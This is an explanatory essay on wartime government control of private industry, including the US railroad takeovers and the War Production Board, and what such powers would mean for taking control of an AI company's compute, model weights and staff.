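# Wartime Government Control of Private Industry and What It Implies for Taking Control of AI Companies

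## The forms of government control and the questions they raise

Wartime government control of private industry means the state decides what private firms make, whom they supply and sometimes who runs or owns them. The United States and Britain used it on a large scale in both world wars, as did the United States in the Korean War (1950–1953). They told factories which orders to fill first, closed gold mines, ran railways and coal mines, and sometimes bought firms. In February 2026 the US government threatened to use a Korean War statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA), against Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In June 2026 it issued an order restricting two of the company's models.

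A government rarely needs to own a firm to control it, though people often call any form of government control a takeover or a nationalisation. The wartime governments had several instruments, which differed in who owned the firm, who gave the orders, who bore the losses and how the control ended.

### From reporting to compulsory purchase

A hypothetical company owns a factory that makes industrial pumps. A manager runs the factory, which sells to waterworks, farms and occasionally the navy. War breaks out, and the government wants the pumps, or the steel and workers needed to make them.

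| Form of control | Who owns the factory | Who gives the orders | Who bears the losses | How control ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | The company | The manager | The company | The government drops the duty to report |
| Priority order | The company | The manager, but the government's order goes first | The government pays for its pumps; the company bears any loss of other custom | The factory delivers the pumps |
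| Allocation | The company | The manager, within the share of steel that the government allows | The company | The allocation expires or the government lifts it |
| Order to stop production | The company | The government decides whether the factory runs at all | The company | The government revokes the order |
| Requisition | The company, though it may lose goods or the use of a building | The government, over whatever it has taken | The government pays for what it takes | The government returns the building; it keeps goods that it has used |
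| Seizure with managers left in place | The company | The government, through the same manager | Disputed: the government bears at least the losses that it causes | The government hands the factory back |
| Compulsory purchase | The government | The government | The government | Only if the government sells |

Compulsory reporting takes the pump company little more than a clerk's time, and it usually comes with other controls. In October 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that directed the American war economy, issued Order L-208 to gold mines. FindLaw, a legal website, reprints the order with the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Mine operators had to keep records of stocks and output for two years, file whatever reports the Board required and open their books to inspectors. Six weeks later the Board also demanded an itemised list of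 machinery, noting what each owner would sell or rent, and a government can use such lists to identify what it could take next.

A priority order, or rated order, is one that a firm must fill before its other orders. The DPA provision in GovInfo's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president put defence contracts ahead of all others and require any capable firm to accept them. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules describes two ratings. A "DO" order outranks all unrated orders, and a "DX" order outranks both DO and unrated orders. If the navy places a DO order for 200 pumps, the pump company must fill it before a waterworks' unrated order. If a missile plant then places a DX order, that order goes ahead of the navy's. The company passes the rating on to its suppliers, so the foundry that makes its castings gives them the same preference. Apart from these obligations, the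 company's manager runs the factory as before.

Under allocation, the government decides who gets a scarce input, regardless of who offered more for it. It may give a pump factory 40 tonnes of steel this quarter and a tank plant 400. Under current American regulations, every allocation order must give start and end dates for each action it requires (eCFR). The owner usually bears the cost. During the First World War, officials used the Lever Act, a 1917 law on food and fuel, to pool coal from different shippers and speed up deliveries. One shipper sued because it received credit for its coal late, after the market price had fallen. The Supreme Court held that the government had neither taken the shipper's property nor implicitly promised to cover the loss (ChanRobles).

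Orders to stop production can hurt owners far more. Under L-208, gold mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop all work except upkeep. Copper mines were short of skilled labour, and the Board hoped that the gold miners would move there. It exempted small mines, and it revoked the order only on 30 June 1945. When the owners sued, the government estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million, but the Supreme Court awarded them nothing. It reasoned that officials had not occupied or used the mines and that the owners' loss was incidental to a lawful regulation of scarce resources. By the same reasoning, the pump company would keep its factory, pay to maintain it and receive no compensation for years of idleness. The table is ordered by the strength of the government's hold, which does not reliably indicate how much the owner loses.

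Under requisition, the government can take a company's property, such as finished pumps, or the use of it, such as a year in its warehouse, but must pay. The original Defense Production Act (GovInfo, 1950) allowed requisition only when the need was urgent, no other source of supply would do, and the government had exhausted every other means of getting the property on fair terms. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953 but renewed the powers over priorities and allocations.

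Seizure gives the government control of the whole business. The government takes possession of the pump factory and operates it, while the company keeps legal title to it. Several American statutes make seizure the penalty for refusing a priority order. One applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" to any plant that can make arms or necessary military supplies (CustomsMobile). A similar provision on naval procurement lets the president take all or part of a factory (GovInfo).

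A company may look much the same the day after the government seizes it. In the coal seizures of 1943 to 1946, the Secretary of the Interior named the president of each mining company "operating manager for the United States", according to *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* on Counsel Stack, a legal website. But the seizures did change the mines' legal position. In a passage on Justia, another legal website, the Supreme Court described seized mines as government facilities "in as complete a sense as if the Government held full title and ownership."

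In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court could not agree on a rule for who bears the losses of a seized business. The government had held Pewee's mine from May to October 1943 to avert a strike. The mine lost $36,128.96 in that time, and a lower court traced $2,241.26 of it to government operation, mainly a wage rise that a federal board had ordered. Four justices, led by Hugo Black, held that whoever runs a business takes its profits and bears its losses, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Justice Stanley Reed objected that this would make the public pay for the losses of railways and mines that had been failing for years. He thought the government should pay only for losses that its own acts added. The other four justices thought Pewee had not shown any loss for which the government owed compensation.

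Suppose the pump factory would have lost $100,000 under its owners, and a wage rise ordered by the government adds $10,000 to the loss. The company would receive $110,000 under Black's rule and $10,000 under Reed's. Only four of the five justices who voted to uphold Pewee's $2,241.26 accepted Black's broader rule, so Reed's is the safer reading of the case.

Compulsory purchase removes this problem because the government buys the factory and takes all later profits and losses. The company is left with only the price to dispute. If the government intends to keep the factory, the purchase is a nationalisation, and only a sale would return the factory to private ownership.

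### Statute and inherent power

Governments have claimed two kinds of authority for these measures. The first comes from statute, in which the legislature grants a power and usually attaches conditions. The second is power that the executive claims to hold without a statute. American lawyers call this inherent power, meaning authority that a president derives from the Constitution. President Truman relied on it when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. The British counterpart is the royal prerogative, the "residue of discretionary or arbitrary authority" that the law still leaves to the Crown.

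That definition appears in Lord Dunedin's opinion in *The Attorney-General and De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (1920), the leading British case, decided by the House of Lords. In May 1916 the War Office took over a hotel on the Thames Embankment in London, citing wartime regulations. The receiver managing the hotel handed it over under protest. The hotel company sued for rent, including £13,520 for the first nine months. The Crown replied that it owed nothing by law, but offered whatever a commission on war losses thought reasonable. In court it argued that the prerogative entitled it to take property for the defence of the realm.

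Lord Dunedin first cited a search of the records, which had found that the Crown negotiated and paid for land before 1708 and afterwards took it under statutes that provided for payment. He found no sign in those statutes that the Crown claimed a right to take land without paying. The Defence Act of 1842 already covered temporary taking in wartime, and it required compensation. Where a statute covers everything a prerogative power could do, he concluded, "it is the statute that rules", since Parliament's conditions would be pointless if ministers could ignore them. The Crown also argued that an Act of 1914 removed the duty to pay, because it allowed wartime regulations to suspend "restrictions" on acquiring land. Dunedin answered that a rule about giving notice is a restriction but a duty to pay is not, so the Crown could take the hotel but owed a fair rent.

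Inherent power appeals to ministers and presidents because it seems to have no limits, whereas they must accept the limits of any statute they act under.

### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids taking private property for public use "without just compensation", and Congress cannot repeal it by ordinary statute. For goods, courts base compensation on market value. The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. New River Collieries* (1923) dealt with coal for the Navy under the Lever Act. The president had fixed a price, the owner rejected it, and a jury set a higher one. When the government takes temporary possession of a business, compensation is usually the reasonable value of the business's use.

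Owners are compensated only if there has been a taking. Pewee's mine kept operating under government control, and its owner won a small award. The gold mines stood idle for more than two years, but their owners got nothing because the Supreme Court found no taking. The distinction was contested even then, as the lower court had sided with the gold-mine owners and Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. It gives a government that wants to spend little a reason to regulate a firm rather than seize it.

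The British rule is less secure because Parliament can change it. In 1942 a British commander had oil installations near Rangoon destroyed the day before Japanese troops arrived. *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964) held that this was an exercise of the prerogative for which the Crown had to pay, unlike damage done in battle. Parliament responded with the *War Damage Act 1965* (1965), which abolished the common-law right to compensation for lawful wartime damage or destruction by the Crown, including for past acts. The Act does not cover the occupation or use of property, so it did not affect claims like the hotel's, though Parliament could abolish those too.

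### Four senses of legitimacy

When people call a takeover legitimate, they may mean that it was lawful, that the owners received fair payment, that those affected accepted it, or that it was temporary and open to challenge. A takeover can meet some of these standards and fail others, and much of the argument about wartime control comes from confusing them.

Courts also treat the lawfulness of an order and payment for it as separate questions, with different remedies. An owner who thinks an order is unlawful can ask a court to stop it, but seeking compensation usually means conceding that the government had the power to act. In the hotel company's case, both sides agreed by the end that the taking was legal and argued only over the rent.

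Acceptance is harder to judge, partly because several groups have to accept the control. In the coal seizure of 1943, the government needed the miners' acceptance more than the owners'. It flew the American flag at every mine, posted placards reading "United States Property!" and appealed to the men to dig as a public duty. Obedience is also weak evidence of acceptance. Lord Atkinson, another of the judges in the hotel case, observed that the owners could have resisted by force, by going to court at once or by protest. They protested, but they also cleared out the guests and helped the army move in. The Spectator (1920) was blunter once the case was over, calling the Crown's position a "monstrous claim".

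A time limit on government control can come from the order itself or from the statute behind it. Most of the DPA's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date then in force. The right to challenge an order may protect owners less than it appears to. The owner of a gold mine closed under L-208 could appeal by letter on grounds of exceptional hardship, but the letter went to the board that had issued the order. The first lawsuit over L-208 began in 1950, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958, thirteen years after the mines were free to reopen, when a judgment could at best have brought the owners money.

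### What a frontier AI company owns

A frontier AI company, or AI lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government might want its compute, its model weights, its staff and their know-how.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes additional chip time. Compute is the most like the pump factory of the four assets because it has a known location and a limited supply. A priority order could put a government job ahead of others, and an allocation could divide chips between labs. But labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so the government might have to send the order to those companies instead.

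Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text and other data until the model performs well. Anyone with the weight files, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, which makes the weights valuable to both governments and thieves. Weights also fit poorly into the old categories of government control. An army that requisitions a warehouse keeps the owner out and can later give the warehouse back. If an agency copies a lab's weights, the lab keeps everything it had except exclusive possession, which the agency can't restore by returning the files because another copy may exist.

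Staff are the hardest part of a company to command. The DPA's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts. L-208 closed the gold mines in the hope that miners would go where the government wanted them, but it did not draft anyone, and the Supreme Court noted that disappointingly few went. Researchers at a seized lab could likewise resign. Some of the know-how of training, such as how to prepare the data or rescue a run that is going wrong, is in code and documents that officials could copy, but the rest is in the researchers' heads and would be lost if they left.

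## The American railroads under federal control, 1917 to 1952

At noon on 28 December 1917 the United States government took possession of almost every railroad in the country. A year earlier the network had 397,014 miles of track and about 1.7 million workers, spread over 2,905 companies. The government rented the lines for 26 months, then gave them back. It seized the whole network four more times between 1943 and 1950, to prevent or end strikes. All five takeovers relied on one sentence in an army spending law for their legal authority.

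### The 1916 Act and the winter of 1917

The Army Appropriations Act of 29 August 1916 let the president, "in time of war", take over any transport system through the Secretary of War. He could use it for troops, war supplies or other purposes connected with the emergency, and displace ordinary traffic as far as necessary. The provision did not set payment for the owners or a date for returning the lines. The country was still at peace when Congress passed the act, but railroad owners and workers were in dispute over the eight-hour day, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* recounts.

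When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railroads first tried to coordinate voluntarily through a committee of executives called the Railroads' War Board. According to *Railroads and Government* (Dixon 1922), a history by a Princeton economist, this fell short because a railroad that sent freight over a rival's emptier track lost the revenue, and federal law barred competing lines from pooling their earnings. The Board asked the attorney general not to prosecute lines that pooled anyway. He replied that he would uphold the law as long as it remained in effect, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a book on the period.

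Officials made the congestion worse with priority tags, which worked much like the priority orders of later wars. Almost any government official could attach one to a shipment, and at times more than 80 per cent of the freight on the rails had one. A tag helped a shipment only if other shipments waited, and by then little untagged freight was left to hold back. Departments also sent export freight to the usual ports without checking whether ships were there to load it. During an exceptionally hard winter, about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal stood on the eastern lines.

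The companies were short of money too. They needed new locomotives and cars, but regulators had been slow to let them raise rates, and investors were putting their savings into war bonds. Workers wanted wages that matched those in other industries and threatened to strike, according to *Transportation*, a chapter on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research.

In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson (1917) praised the railroad executives' patriotism but argued that they had no authority to compensate a railroad that gave up traffic for the common good. He also wanted one person to manage borrowing by both the railroads and the Treasury so that the two would not compete for the same investors.

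Dixon was not sure that the traffic problem alone required a takeover. There was no congestion west of Chicago, and he thought the companies might have coped fairly well in the East if Congress had suspended the antitrust law for the war. He found the financial and labour reasons stronger, because only the government could give the railroads priority for steel, supply capital at short notice and settle the wage demands. On balance he judged the takeover justified, as did most people who studied the question at the time.

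### How McAdoo ran the lines

Wilson appointed his Treasury Secretary, William G. McAdoo, Director General of Railroads and head of a new agency, the United States Railroad Administration. In the proclamation, Wilson (1917) told company boards, officers and employees to keep running the trains in their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise. McAdoo's orders overrode those of state and federal regulators. Creditors could still sue a railroad, but they could not seize its operating property without McAdoo's consent.

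McAdoo soon separated the operation of the railroads from the companies that owned them. He divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each. He required these directors and the managers below them to give up their company posts, citing the biblical phrase "no man can serve two masters". Other executives stayed with the companies to look after shareholders and creditors, with no say in operations. The government thus kept the industry's expertise while removing a manager's reason to favour his old employer.

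Because the lines no longer competed, the Administration could send freight by the shortest or emptiest route and use cars and locomotives wherever it needed them. It moved fast through traffic between Chicago and the East onto the northern main lines, which freed the tracks around Pittsburgh for local freight. It cut passenger trains, merged ticket offices, stopped the railroads from advertising against one another and ordered standard designs of locomotive and car. The Director General's *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918) put the yearly saving from closing offices and cutting advertising at $23.6 million. McAdoo also claimed to have cut the number of highly paid officers by 400, but that left out the staff of his new regional and central offices. When they are included, his own table shows a reduction of 264, from 2,325 to 2,061. The $4.6 million he reported saving in salaries does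 take them into account.

Workers gained a good deal. The lowest-paid received raises of up to 43 per cent over their December 1915 wages, while those already earning $250 a month got none. McAdoo recognised the eight-hour day as the basis for pay, although his wage commission had advised leaving hours unchanged until the war ended. He also ordered equal pay for women and for Black employees doing the same work as white men.

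To cover these wages and the rising price of fuel and supplies, he raised freight rates by an average of 25 per cent and set a minimum passenger fare of 3 cents a mile. Before the war, a railroad that wanted higher rates had to justify them to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator, which could suspend an increase while it investigated. Under federal control, the president could file new rates and start charging them at once. The ICC could hear complaints only afterwards, and it had to take into account that the railroads were no longer competing.

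### What the owners received

Congress set the terms for compensating the owners three months after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act of 21 March 1918 (reproduced by GovInfo). The president could promise each railroad a yearly rent no higher than its average annual operating income over the three years ending 30 June 1917. Operating income meant revenue minus running costs and taxes, adjusted for what the railroad paid or received for shared equipment and tracks. Interest on the railroad's debts was not deducted.

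Take an invented company, the Prairie Central, with no such adjustments to make.

| Year to 30 June | Revenue | Running costs and taxes | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | $40 million | $32 million | $8 million |
| 1916 | $48 million | $35 million | $13 million |
| 1917 | $50 million | $38 million | $12 million |

The three incomes total $33 million, so the maximum rent is their average, $11 million a year. For 26 months the company would receive 26/12 of that, or about $23.8 million. The company pays bond interest, federal war taxes and dividends out of the rent. It cannot raise dividends above their earlier regular rate without the president's approval.

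The government pays the company the same rent however well the railroad does. If the Prairie Central takes in $60 million in 1918 and costs $54 million to run, the government earns $6 million, pays the company $11 million in rent and loses $5 million. If revenue reaches $66 million at the same cost, the government earns $12 million and keeps $1 million after rent. The company's only stake in how efficiently the government runs the railroad is the condition of the property it gets back.

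The railroad could refuse a contract, but it would still be taken over. The president could then pay it up to 90 per cent of its estimated rent, here $9.9 million a year, while three referees appointed by the ICC worked out fair compensation. If either side rejected the result, the Court of Claims decided. If the court set the figure at $11.5 million, the company would receive another $1.6 million for each year, with 6 per cent interest. If the court set it at $9 million, the company would owe back $0.9 million for each year, also with 6 per cent interest.

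The Act also required the government to return each railroad in substantially as good repair as it had found it. The standard contract measured this by the work done and allowed for inflation. If the Prairie Central had spent $6 million a year on upkeep before the takeover and prices then rose by half, the government would have to spend about $9 million a year to do the same work. If it spent only $7 million, the company could claim roughly $2 million. The government could also order improvements, such as a new freight yard, and charge the company for them, but it then had to raise the rent it paid the company by a reasonable return on the cost.

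McAdoo's lawyers and the companies did not finish negotiating the standard contract until late October 1918, ten months after the takeover. The companies wanted the right to sue after the war over customers they had lost when the government sent traffic elsewhere. The Administration refused because it believed the rent already covered that damage. By the end of federal control, 161 large railroads had signed contracts for rent totaling $812.5 million a year, while 57 large railroads and terminal companies had not signed. The rent for all the property the government took came to about $945 million a year.

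Many people thought this far too generous, but Dixon disagreed after looking at the three years used for the average. The first was one of the industry's poorest in recent memory. The second was its best ever, with about $300 million more in operating income than the first. He accepted that the formula hurt some companies. The Southern Railway, for example, refused a contract because it had spent heavily on improvements that had not yet raised its earnings. The Act let the president depart from the average in such cases if he found it plainly unfair.

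Congress was firmer about when control would end than about the price. The International News Service reported on 4 January 1918 that the administration's first bill would have kept the railroads under federal control until Congress ordered their return. Several politicians expected control to outlast the war unless it failed outright. The final Act limited control to 21 months after the president proclaimed that ratifications of the peace treaty had been exchanged. Congress also wrote into the Act that it was emergency legislation and implied nothing about future public ownership.

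That deadline protected owners less than it appeared to, because it was counted from the exchange of peace treaty ratifications, and nobody could set that date in advance. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States and Germany did not exchange ratifications of a separate treaty until November 1921. If Congress had not passed another law, the government could have kept the railroads until August 1923.

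### The deficit and the quarrel over results

James C. Davis, a later Director General, told President Coolidge that the government's expenses had exceeded its receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months, or about $43 million a month, Time reported. The railroads also claimed $768 million for neglected upkeep, and how much the government owed for it was still in dispute years after the property was returned.

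Much of the deficit came from a choice about prices, though critics took it as proof that officials could not run a railroad. McAdoo's pay increases applied from January 1918, while the higher freight rates took effect only in June, and the government owed rent throughout. He admitted at the time that his estimate of revenue from the new rates was partly guesswork. A private company with the same costs would have had to raise its rates sooner or cut its spending, if regulators let it. The government could instead charge shippers less than the service cost and have taxpayers cover the difference.

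Private managers did not do better immediately. The *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921) shows the large railroads' net earnings available for capital purposes falling from $516 million in 1919 to $62 million in 1920. Running costs rose from about 85 to 94 per cent of revenue. The comparison is imperfect because the railroads were still under federal control for the first two months of 1920 and a large wage award came later that year. Still, these figures make it hard to attribute the whole deficit to government management.

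McAdoo reported that the eastern lines had cleared their backlog by September 1918, with no loaded cars above the normal number. He was judging his own work, though, and the end of winter helped. The War Board had also begun a plan to direct freight centrally just before the takeover, and nobody can say how much of the backlog that plan would have cleared. Dixon called the first year of federal control necessary and, on the whole, successful. He found the second unsatisfactory because everyone was waiting to learn who would own the railroads next. He also thought that private companies could adopt many of the Administration's methods, which weakened the case for keeping the lines in public hands.

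### The Plumb Plan and the return of the lines

Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* records McAdoo's proposal to extend federal control by five years. He argued that 21 months was too short to plan improvements for a national system. The government had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 on the grounds of wartime need, but after the armistice it needed the companies' cooperation. Congress did not agree to the extension, and in January 1919 Walker D. Hines, McAdoo's deputy and a former railroad executive, succeeded him.

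The railroad unions wanted to go further. Glenn Plumb, a lawyer who worked for them, proposed that the government buy the railroads and pay the owners with public bonds. A public corporation would run the lines under fifteen directors, with five each chosen by the president, the operating managers and the other employees. The government and the workforce would share any surplus. Unlike the wartime rental, this was nationalisation, and it would have given workers a share of control that neither McAdoo nor the companies had offered.

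In the congressional hearings published as *Extension of Government Control of Railroads*, the president of a league that favoured public ownership of natural monopolies said recent events had shifted the burden of proof onto opponents of public ownership. The unions wanted federal control to continue because it had brought them higher pay and shorter hours. But shippers had paid higher rates, taxpayers were covering a large deficit, and the railroad companies wanted their property back. In a year of strikes and fear of revolution, opponents attacked the plan as a step towards socialism or worse. A bill based on the plan reached the House in August 1919 but never became law.

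Congress chose private ownership with much tighter regulation. The U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920) ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on 1 March 1920. The government continued to guarantee the railroads' earnings for six months, at a cost Davis later put at $536 million. The ICC gained power to set minimum rates and supervise the companies' finances. It was to set rates that gave the railroads as a whole a fair return, according to a summary of the *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act*, as the law was also known. A line that earned more than 6 per cent had to put half the excess into its own reserve and half into a fund for weaker lines.

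The same Act expressly preserved the president's wartime power of 1916. The U.S. Code's *Control of transportation systems in time of war* still gives the president this power, which covers only transport, with the Secretary of Defense in place of the Secretary of War.

### Seizures to stop strikes

Roosevelt used the power in March 1942 to seize a single line, the Toledo, Peoria & Western, whose president had refused to let arbitrators settle a strike. The government kept that railroad until October 1945. Its later seizures of the whole network were responses to threats from the unions, and it did not repeat McAdoo's reorganisation. Federal officials took formal possession, while the companies' own managers kept running the trains.

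| Seizure of the national network | Length | Who held the railroads | How the unions responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1943 to January 1944 | 22 days | The Army | Three unions called off their strike |
| May 1946 | 9 days | The Office of Defense Transportation | Two unions struck for two days |
| May to July 1948 | 60 days | The Army | Three unions called off their strike; a court forbade them to walk out |
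| August 1950 to May 1952 | Nearly 21 months | The Army | Workers staged several strikes and mass sick calls |

The first of these takeovers worked as the government hoped. Of the five unions that represented train crews and switchmen, two had already agreed to let Roosevelt settle their wage claim. The other three gave up their strike once the Army took over. Few union leaders wanted to be seen striking against the Army in wartime.

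Truman seized the railroads on 17 May 1946, when the fighting had ended but the country was still legally at war. Six days later the engineers and trainmen went on strike, and most trains stopped because the government had no one else to drive them. On 25 May Truman asked Congress for power to draft strikers into the armed forces. While he was speaking, an aide handed him a note saying that the unions had settled on his terms. His threat got the trains moving, although he did not have the power to carry it out. The House passed his bill that same day, but the Senate rejected the draft provision.

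The unions lost patience during the last seizure, which Truman ordered in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Congress had not declared war over Korea, but his lawyers had a basis for using the 1916 Act because the state of war with Japan had not formally ended. With the railroads under federal control, officials could treat a strike as interference with government operations and ask judges to stop it. Yard workers called in sick in large numbers in December 1950 and again early in 1951. Courts fined their union for contempt, and the Army threatened to dismiss those who stayed out. In March 1952 train crews struck on parts of the New York Central until a federal judge ordered them back.

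The unions had good reason to view federal control differently than they had in 1919. McAdoo had raised pay within months of taking over. In 1950 the Army mostly kept existing terms during the wage dispute, so the workers lost their main means of pressure and the companies had less reason to settle.

The Army still held the railroads on 12 and 13 May 1952, when the Supreme Court heard argument over Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman claimed no statute like the 1916 Act as authority for that seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), lawyers for the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, the engine drivers' union, argued on the side of the steel companies. The railroad dispute ended that month, and the Army returned the lines on 23 May, ten days before the Court ruled.

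## The War Production Board, 1942 to 1945

During the Second World War the United States government left most factories with their owners and managers. It directed them mainly through the War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created on 16 January 1942, less than six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Board ranked orders, rationed materials and banned some kinds of production, while the Army, the Navy and a few other agencies bought the weapons under contracts with private companies.

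### The Board's predecessors and powers

Bernard Baruch, who had run a similar board in the First World War, argued for years afterwards that one powerful bureau should direct any future war economy. In August 1939 Roosevelt asked a panel of businessmen for a mobilisation plan, and the panel recommended much the same thing. Roosevelt dissolved it in November and kept its report secret until after the war. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) traces the weaker bodies he set up instead. He started with an advisory commission in May 1940. *Executive Order 8629* (Roosevelt, 1941) then established the Office of Production Management, with a former president of General Motors and a union leader in joint charge.

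*Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of how the car industry converted to war work, attributes much of the delay before Pearl Harbor to these bodies' lack of authority. They could negotiate with manufacturers but rarely compel them. *Executive Order 9040* (Roosevelt, 1942) transferred the Office's powers to the new Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears.

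Two statutes supported the new arrangement. The First War Powers Act, of 18 December 1941, let the president move functions between agencies and free war contracts from the usual purchasing rules. Nine days later he gave the contracting power to the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission, which was responsible for merchant shipping, according to a Federal Reserve circular (1942). The Second War Powers Act, of March 1942, strengthened the president's power to set priorities and allocate materials, which Congress had granted in 1940 and widened in 1941. He could allocate any material or facility that defence needs had made scarce. Anyone who wilfully broke an order risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. *War Production in 1944*, a Board report, also lists requisitioning among the Board's powers under this act. Unlike the railroad provision of 1916, the allocation power let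 the government direct a business without taking possession of it, so the government usually owed the owner no compensation.

In early 1942 Nelson gave up his most direct means of controlling production by agreeing that the Army and Navy could order weapons without the Board's approval. He was still responsible for production, but the military decided what to buy. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that he had much choice, since the Board did not have the staff to review so many contracts.

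The services also gained influence inside the Board. Their officers sat on its committees and worked in its offices, where they could delay decisions they disliked. In 1942 some officials wanted to put the military in charge of the whole economy. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's (1946) official history, reports that Roosevelt and Congress refused, with the support of a Senate committee on war spending led by Harry Truman.

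### Why priority ratings failed

At first officials tried to direct production with priority orders. They sorted contracts into classes A, B and C, each with ten grades, and a manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. But an official who gave a contract anything less than A-1 could be blamed if the goods arrived late, so A-1 ratings multiplied. Contractors then passed the same rating on to their suppliers. In November 1941 officials divided A-1 into ten new grades, and later added higher ones.

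Ratings ranked orders but didn't limit their total. Suppose a mill can roll 100,000 tons of steel a month and receives top-rated military orders for 150,000. The ratings put those orders ahead of a toaster maker's, but they don't show which 50,000 tons should wait. Suppliers filled equally rated orders by date of receipt, so the Navy might get electrical equipment for a ship a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed at once.

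The services were also ordering more than the country could make. Their programmes for 1942 came to about $60 billion, but the Board estimated that only about $40 billion was feasible. Output beat that estimate by about 10 per cent but still fell far short of the programmes. For 1943, according to Wanek, the services asked for $110 billion, and the Board pressed them into cutting this to about $80 billion. Until they accepted such cuts, each unfinished order tied up materials that another factory needed. Inspectors found shipyards holding steel that they could not use for 18 months while builders of urgently needed escort ships were short of it.

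The Board first tried to replace ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each large manufacturer reported its contracts, stocks and needs, and the Board decided how much material the manufacturer could buy. The plan covered about 10,000 contractors and a long list of materials. The reports exposed excessive stockpiles, but the Board did not have enough staff to process the reports, and the Army and some large manufacturers objected to the plan. Time reported that the plan failed because of its own red tape.

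### One tank order under the Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, replaced its existing system for allocating materials with the Controlled Materials Plan. Board officials had just returned from Britain impressed by its system for allocating steel. Eberstadt brought British advisers, military officers and car industry engineers together behind locked doors until they agreed on a compromise. He limited the plan to steel, copper and aluminium. Few weapons could be made without at least one of these metals, so an agency that received less metal would have to scale back the rest of its programme.

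The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) describes the paperwork in enough detail to follow an order. In an example with invented quantities, the Army wants 1,000 tanks and asks its contractors for a bill of materials, a list of the metal needed for each one. A finished tank contains 30 tons of steel, but a factory has to buy 40 because it loses some to scrap and rejected parts. The Army therefore claims 40,000 tons. It also states how long before delivery the steel has to leave the mill, since steel for a June tank may have to arrive in February.

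The Board's Requirements Committee adds the Army's claim to those of the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the other agencies entitled to apply. Seven agencies could apply when the Board announced the plan, and fourteen could by August 1943 (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). The claims exceed the expected supply, so the committee gives the Army less steel than it asked for. The Army then has to divide the steel among its own weapons, and it allots 36,000 tons to tanks, enough to build 900.

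One company has a contract for 300 of those tanks, so the Army gives it an allotment of 12,000 tons of steel. The allotment comes with a number that identifies the programme and the month and works like a ration ticket. The company uses 9,000 tons itself, mostly for hulls, and passes 3,000 to the firm that makes its transmissions. That firm keeps 2,500 and passes 500 to a forge that makes gears. The forge sends the number to a steel mill with its order, and the mill ships the steel and reports the shipment to the Board. No company in the chain may pass on more than it received.

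The tank company's bill leaves out equipment that the Army buys separately and supplies to the company. It also leaves out the metal in a long list of standard goods sold to many kinds of customer. Makers of those goods got their metal directly from the Board, because tracing every small item to a particular weapon would have been practically impossible.

The plan set a limit, which priority ratings had not done. This difference would also matter to a government rationing AI chips. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 per cent more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, still about a tenth more than it expected the mills to produce, perhaps to keep them under pressure.

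A tank factory could have all its steel and still run short of bearings or valves, because the Controlled Materials Plan did not ration finished components. In February 1943 the Board issued an order that let it set delivery schedules for the scarcest parts and move orders from overloaded plants to idle ones. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, ran this part of the Board's work. He and Eberstadt wanted control of the same divisions, and that month Nelson dismissed Eberstadt and gave Wilson both jobs. The Controlled Materials Plan did not begin until April and became compulsory only in July.

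Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe Eberstadt's plan as a retreat from more ambitious controls, even though it looks like central planning. Officials in Washington had previously tried to set each large plant's supply of many materials. Now they set totals for three metals and left the services and contractors to divide the metal. The plan also confirmed the military's hold on procurement, because manufacturers now depended on the services for metal as well as contracts.

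### The end of civilian car making

The Board also freed materials by banning civilian production. Carmakers were the obvious target because in 1940 they sold 3.7 million vehicles and used more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. Only 8 per cent of their workforce had moved to defence work. Sales were recovering from the Depression, and the companies did not want to give up good business for weapons contracts that might end at any time.

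In April 1941 William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who led the Office of Production Management, proposed the first restrictions, under which the companies would make 20 per cent fewer cars for six months from August. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted a cut of 21.5 per cent, medium-sized firms accepted 15 per cent, and small firms were exempt. Knudsen measured the cut against a record year, so it did little to reduce sales. A rival agency for civilian supply thought this far too weak and announced a 50 per cent cut without consulting him. After a dispute over who had the authority, Knudsen ordered a compulsory cut, usually given as 43 per cent, for the year from August 1941.

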